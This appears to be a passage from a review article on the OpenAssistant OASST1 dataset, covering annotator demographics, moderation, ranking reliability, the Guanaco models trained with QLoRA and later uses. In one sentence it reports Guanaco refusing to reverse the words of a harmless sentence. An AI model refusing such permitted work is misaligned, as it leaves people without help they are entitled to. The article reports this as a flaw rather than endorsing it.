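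Other open models overtook these within months. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) update named Tulu-2-DPO-70B and Yi-34B-Chat the best open models and reported promising results from models with only 7 billion parameters. It also replaced the Elo calculation with a method that gives much more stable ratings, which is another reason not to read much into small differences in the early tables. By April 2025 the site had evaluated over 400 models, according to LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025).

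There is less outside evidence on the project's reward models. Meta used one as a baseline in *Llama 2*, in July 2023, and found that its own reward models predicted people's choices better. In 2024, Wang, Dong and colleagues presented a preference dataset from the chip company NVIDIA in *HelpSteer2*. They argued that preference data such as OpenAssistant's rankings need updating to remain effective for reward models as language models get stronger.

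## How good the data is and how others have used it

Most doubts about OASST1 concern the people who wrote it and how well they checked each other's work, though preference data may also go out of date as models improve.

### Who the volunteers were

Both versions of the paper report that 89.1% of the annotators identify as male and that their median age is 26. The evidence is a Google Forms survey that the project announced on its Discord server. The survey had 226 responses in the April version and 270 in the October version, about 2% of the more than 13,500 volunteers. In April, 201 respondents were men, 10 were women, 5 chose "non-binary / other" and 10 preferred not to answer, so 88.9% were men. No whole number of people out of 226 or 270 gives 89.1%, so the published share probably comes from another count of the same survey.

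The 226 respondents were far from a random sample, so the usual margin of error for a sample that size, about four percentage points, does not apply. Respondents had to be on Discord around the time of the announcement and comfortable with a form in English. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues pointed out both problems in April, and planned to e-mail registered users and translate the survey. About 27% of the messages are in Spanish, and the survey probably missed many of the people who wrote them. The survey is good evidence that the Discord community was mostly male, but weak evidence about the volunteers as a whole.

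The text also doesn't represent the volunteers evenly, because a small number of heavy contributors wrote a large part of it. Their interests and values therefore have more influence on the dataset than anyone else's. Users of the data can partly correct for this by using the user ID on each message to limit how many they take from one writer. They cannot do the same for reviewers or rankers, because the files contain only averaged labels and merged rankings. They also cannot give more weight to under-represented groups, because no field records a writer's age, gender or country.

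Even so, the survey is more than most projects offer. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, note that OpenAI reported its annotators' demographics for InstructGPT but that most human-written preference datasets since then have not included them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a similar finding that model developers virtually stopped describing their annotators after 2022.

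### Machine-written text

OpenAssistant's files label the 8,576 known machine-written messages and have a field for the model that wrote each one, so these messages are easy to remove. Unlabelled text from ChatGPT is a bigger problem. The paper gives no estimate of how much remained despite the project's ban on it and search for telltale phrases.

That search could also flag volunteers who hadn't copied anything, because they were supposed to write as though they were a language model.

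Other projects had the same problem. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) calls it alarming that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, had started using language models to produce text they were supposed to write themselves. OpenAssistant's volunteers were unpaid, but points and leaderboards still gave them a reason to cheat, and the April version of the paper warns that some may have entered data automatically. It is safe to call OASST1 mostly human-written, but that may not be enough for a study that compares human with machine writing.

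### What moderation removed

To test its moderation, the project ran Detoxify, an automatic classifier for offensive language, on 74,781 messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. In the April version, the 3,422 deleted messages have an average toxicity score of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for the 71,359 retained ones. The averages for sexually explicit content are 1.39% and 0.18%. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues concluded that the moderation was effective.

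The scores do show that offensive messages were more likely to disappear than harmless ones. They don't show how many offensive messages the volunteers missed. Suppose that each score is the probability that a message is toxic. Then

- deleted messages: 3,422 × 4.625% ≈ 158 toxic messages,
- retained messages: 71,359 × 0.988% ≈ 705 toxic messages.

On this reading, more than four-fifths of the toxic messages stayed in the dataset. The true share is probably much lower, because a classifier gives even harmless messages scores slightly above zero, and those scores add up across 71,359 messages. Someone would have to read a random sample of the retained messages to find out.

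The average among deleted messages is low because many of them had the wrong language tag, poor grammar or factual errors, or were below another deleted message in the tree.

Detoxify also misses some kinds of harm. It checks for insults, threats, obscenity, sexual content and attacks on people's identity, so a polite reply with instructions for a bomb could score close to zero. Users can set a stricter limit on offensive language with the Detoxify scores in the published files, but they need other tools to find dangerous advice. The April version acknowledges that unsafe content may remain and recommends using the project's models only for academic research, although the dataset's licence allows commercial use.

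### How reliable the ratings and rankings are

In the April survey, 59% of respondents agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were "really high quality", 30% were neutral and 11% disagreed. This is a lukewarm result from people who were probably among the project's keenest supporters, since 94% were glad to have contributed. Reviewers had instructions to look up facts and skip replies they could not judge, but nobody recorded how often they did so. The survey also measures only their impressions, so it cannot reveal errors they overlooked.

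Outsiders cannot work out how often the rankers agreed, because the project published only the merged rankings. Other datasets suggest that agreement was probably modest. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured agreement using Cohen's κ, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It reports 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs of replies, and 0.389 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2.

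Some disagreement among rankers does little damage. In an experiment reported in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random share of pairs, then trained reward models on the result. The models still performed fairly well on all the datasets tested. Random mistakes partly cancel out because they point in different directions, but a reward model learns a mistake that most rankers share as if it were a real preference.

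Favouring longer replies may be a mistake of this kind. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people as they read pairs of English replies from OASST1 and chose the better one. The researchers picked 360 prompts and the two most contrasting replies to each. Preferred replies had significantly more words than rejected ones. This comparison probably uses OASST1's own rankings, as the study's analysis of reading times does. If so, OASST1's volunteers tended to favour longer replies, although the guidelines told them to ignore length. But longer replies are often more complete, so the result alone does not prove a bias.

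The eye-tracking study doesn't give a usable agreement rate. It lists 214 of 652 replies as unanimous, but each participant judged only 30 of 45 assigned prompts. If participants skipped prompts at random, all three people assigned to a prompt would have judged it only about 30% of the time ((2/3)³). The low share of unanimous replies may therefore reflect missing judgments more than disagreement. The abstract describes the replies as "LLM-generated", although people wrote most of them.

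*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper from NVIDIA, is more critical. In a passage that covers OpenAssistant's data, it reports that earlier work had found such datasets noisy, which leaves reward models unable to separate replies of similar quality. It also mentions many concerns about the quality of Anthropic's comparisons, so the problem was not limited to data made by volunteers.

### Guanaco

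The best-known outside use of OASST1 came within weeks of its release, when Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) used it to train a family of chatbots called Guanaco. They trained the chatbots with the method presented in their paper *QLoRA*, which can fine-tune very large models on a single graphics card.

QLoRA compresses the base model's parameters from 16 bits to 4 and then leaves them unchanged. The 16 possible values are spaced so that a typical model uses each about equally often. Training adjusts only the low-rank adapters, at normal precision. For LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, this cut the memory needed for training from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48.

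To build their training data, Dettmers and colleagues started at each opening prompt and followed the highest-ranked reply at every level of the tree. They report 9,209 examples in their paper, but the training file they published has 9,846. Either count is roughly one conversation per finished tree. They didn't use a reward model or reinforcement learning. They used the volunteers' rankings only to select good demonstrations, which avoids the mismatch that Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues blamed for their weak RLHF results.

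The team trained LLaMA models on seven other datasets in the same way. For the chat scores in this table, GPT-4 graded answers to 80 prompts written to test Vicuna, with ChatGPT's score set to 100. All the models have 13 billion parameters.

| Training data | Examples | Chat score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1, highest-ranked replies | 9,209 | 90.4 | 46.4 |
| Alpaca | 51,942 | 69.4 | 47.8 |
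| Anthropic's comparisons, preferred replies | 160,800 | 62.5 | 44.6 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 240,670 | 60.5 | 48.1 |
| Chip2 | 210,289 | 59.5 | 41.6 |
| Longform | 23,700 | 53.6 | 43.2 |
| Self-Instruct | 82,612 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| FLAN v2 | about 450,000 | 47.0 | 51.4 |

OASST1 is the smallest dataset in the table and has by far the highest chat score. Fine-tuning on it barely changed LLaMA's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which was 46.9 without any fine-tuning. FLAN v2, a huge collection of language tasks recast as instructions, came first on MMLU and last in chat. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that quality matters far more than size, but also that a dataset has to suit the task. The second conclusion fits the table better, because OASST1 consists of conversations with an assistant and the chat score measures how well a model handles such conversations.

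The comparison was slightly uneven because the team cut the training replies from most datasets at 128 tokens but let OASST1 conversations run to 512. Models trained on short replies tend to write short replies, and GPT-4 may score those lower. The length limits can't explain OASST1's whole lead, because Anthropic's data had a limit of 768 tokens and Longform 1,024, and both scored far below OASST1.

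The largest Guanaco model, with 65 billion parameters, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, give or take 4.4 points. Head-to-head comparisons gave a less clear picture:

| Judge | Prompts | Guanaco-65B (Elo) | ChatGPT (Elo) | Guanaco's implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 from Vicuna | 1023 | 916 | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 80 from Vicuna | 1022 | 966 | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 953 from OASST1 | 1008 | 1015 | 49% |

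Guanaco's lead disappears on the largest set of prompts. The team took those prompts from a part of OASST1 it had kept out of training, so they should, if anything, have suited a model trained on the rest. The human ratings also look noisy, because the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco scored about the same as the 33-billion-parameter version. Dettmers and colleagues disagreed about many of the answers and warned that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy. The safest conclusion is that about 9,000 well-chosen conversations were enough to make a strong base model pleasant to talk to.

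They were not enough to make it reliable. Guanaco named the wrong singer for an old song with complete confidence, and refused to reverse the words of a harmless sentence. It also called 1833 a prime number and in the same answer gave it several factors. (The right answer is 3 × 13 × 47, and the paper's own correction is wrong as well.)

The paper also compares Guanaco with OpenAssistant's 33-billion-parameter RLHF model, but this comparison is best ignored because every score in OpenAssistant's row is identical to Vicuna's, which looks like a copying error. The listed scores are 94.9% of ChatGPT's for the RLHF model and 97.8% for the Guanaco of that size, which would otherwise suggest that imitating the best replies worked at least as well as the project's reinforcement learning.

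Guanaco also provides some evidence on the earlier doubts about the data. On CrowS, a test of how readily a model produces stereotyped sentences, LLaMA-65B scored 66.6 and Guanaco-65B scored 43.5, where lower is less biased. By this measure, training on data from mostly male volunteers did not make the model more prejudiced, although Dettmers and colleagues cautioned that other kinds of bias might behave differently. They also described Guanaco as the only top model trained without proprietary data, reasoning that OASST1's guidelines forbade the use of GPT models. This assumes the volunteers complied. When asked for the time, Guanaco replied that "as an AI language model" it could not know, a phrase it could have picked up from copied ChatGPT text or from volunteers who followed the guidelines.

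The project took the same approach in August 2023, when it published its own "Guanaco-style" selection of the best threads, with 12,947 conversations for training (OpenAssistant, 2023).

### In later training mixtures

By the end of 2023, developers were combining OpenAssistant's conversations with many other datasets. Ryan, Held and Yang list them in the fine-tuning data of Tülu 2, a family of open models, and of OpenChat 3.5, on which the chatbot Starling is built. For the next stage of training, which needs preferences between replies, the developers of Tülu 2 and Starling used datasets judged by GPT-4 instead of the volunteers' rankings.

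OpenAssistant also added other languages to the training data of models that their developers intended for English. Ryan and colleagues found that about 13% of Tülu 2's fine-tuning data was not in English. After fine-tuning, the model was better at reading comprehension in all nine languages they tested, and at finding answers in a passage in six of them. OpenAssistant supplied 11,441 of the non-English samples, while 141,970 came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, so only a small part of the improvement can be credited to OpenAssistant.

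Bengali shows the limits of training on few examples in a language. Tülu 2's fine-tuning data had just 71 Bengali examples, and the model's score for finding answers in Bengali fell by 8.2%. OASST1 has only 82 Bengali messages, so it could hardly have made up for the shortage.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to opinion surveys with those of people in seven countries. Fine-tuning and preference training moved every model closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. OpenAssistant's English-speaking volunteers alone cannot explain this shift, because it also occurred in Zephyr, a model whose fine-tuning and preference data came from other sources. The researchers did not retrain any model without a particular dataset, so their results cannot isolate the effect of OpenAssistant's data.

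### Openness and newer datasets

OpenAssistant still does well on openness. For one of the project's Pythia models, the European Open Source AI Index (December 2025 version) lists the data and weights as available for both the base model and the finished assistant, along with the training code, its documentation and an open licence. It lists no ready-made software package, and it counts the preprint as only partial documentation because the preprint doesn't describe how EleutherAI built Pythia. Some pages that recorded the training hardware have gone offline. The good result is partly due to Pythia, since the project's LLaMA versions used a base model with a restrictive licence.

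Later datasets have tried to fix some of OASST1's weaknesses, for example by replacing the human judges. *TaP* (2025) describes a method for generating preference data automatically and compares language models with people as annotators. People agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, people and models agreed roughly 80% to 90% of the time, and models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that the models reliably reflect human preferences.

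Using models to rate answers is cheaper and more consistent than recruiting volunteers, but models that share a bias would agree with each other and still be wrong. In the Guanaco tests, GPT-4's answers got an Elo rating of 1348 when GPT-4 judged them and 1176 when people did.

Another approach keeps human judges and records more about what they thought. In HelpSteer2, between three and five people judged each pair. Its successor, HelpSteer3, also records how strongly each annotator preferred one reply, on a scale from 1 to 3 in either direction. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test of whether those strengths are informative, which set aside one annotator's judgment at a time and checked whether it agreed with the others. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher where the others had expressed strong preferences than where they had expressed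 weak ones, so the strengths carry some information, but not much. Nobody can run this check on OASST1, because it requires the individual judgments.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends routinely publishing individual annotators' judgments, because disagreement often reflects real differences in values rather than mistakes. It also recommends that developers choose annotators who resemble the people a model will serve, and record enough about them to correct any imbalance afterwards. OpenAssistant accepted anyone who volunteered. An open website can attract thousands of people this way, but recording those details would mean asking people about themselves when they sign up, and some would probably leave.
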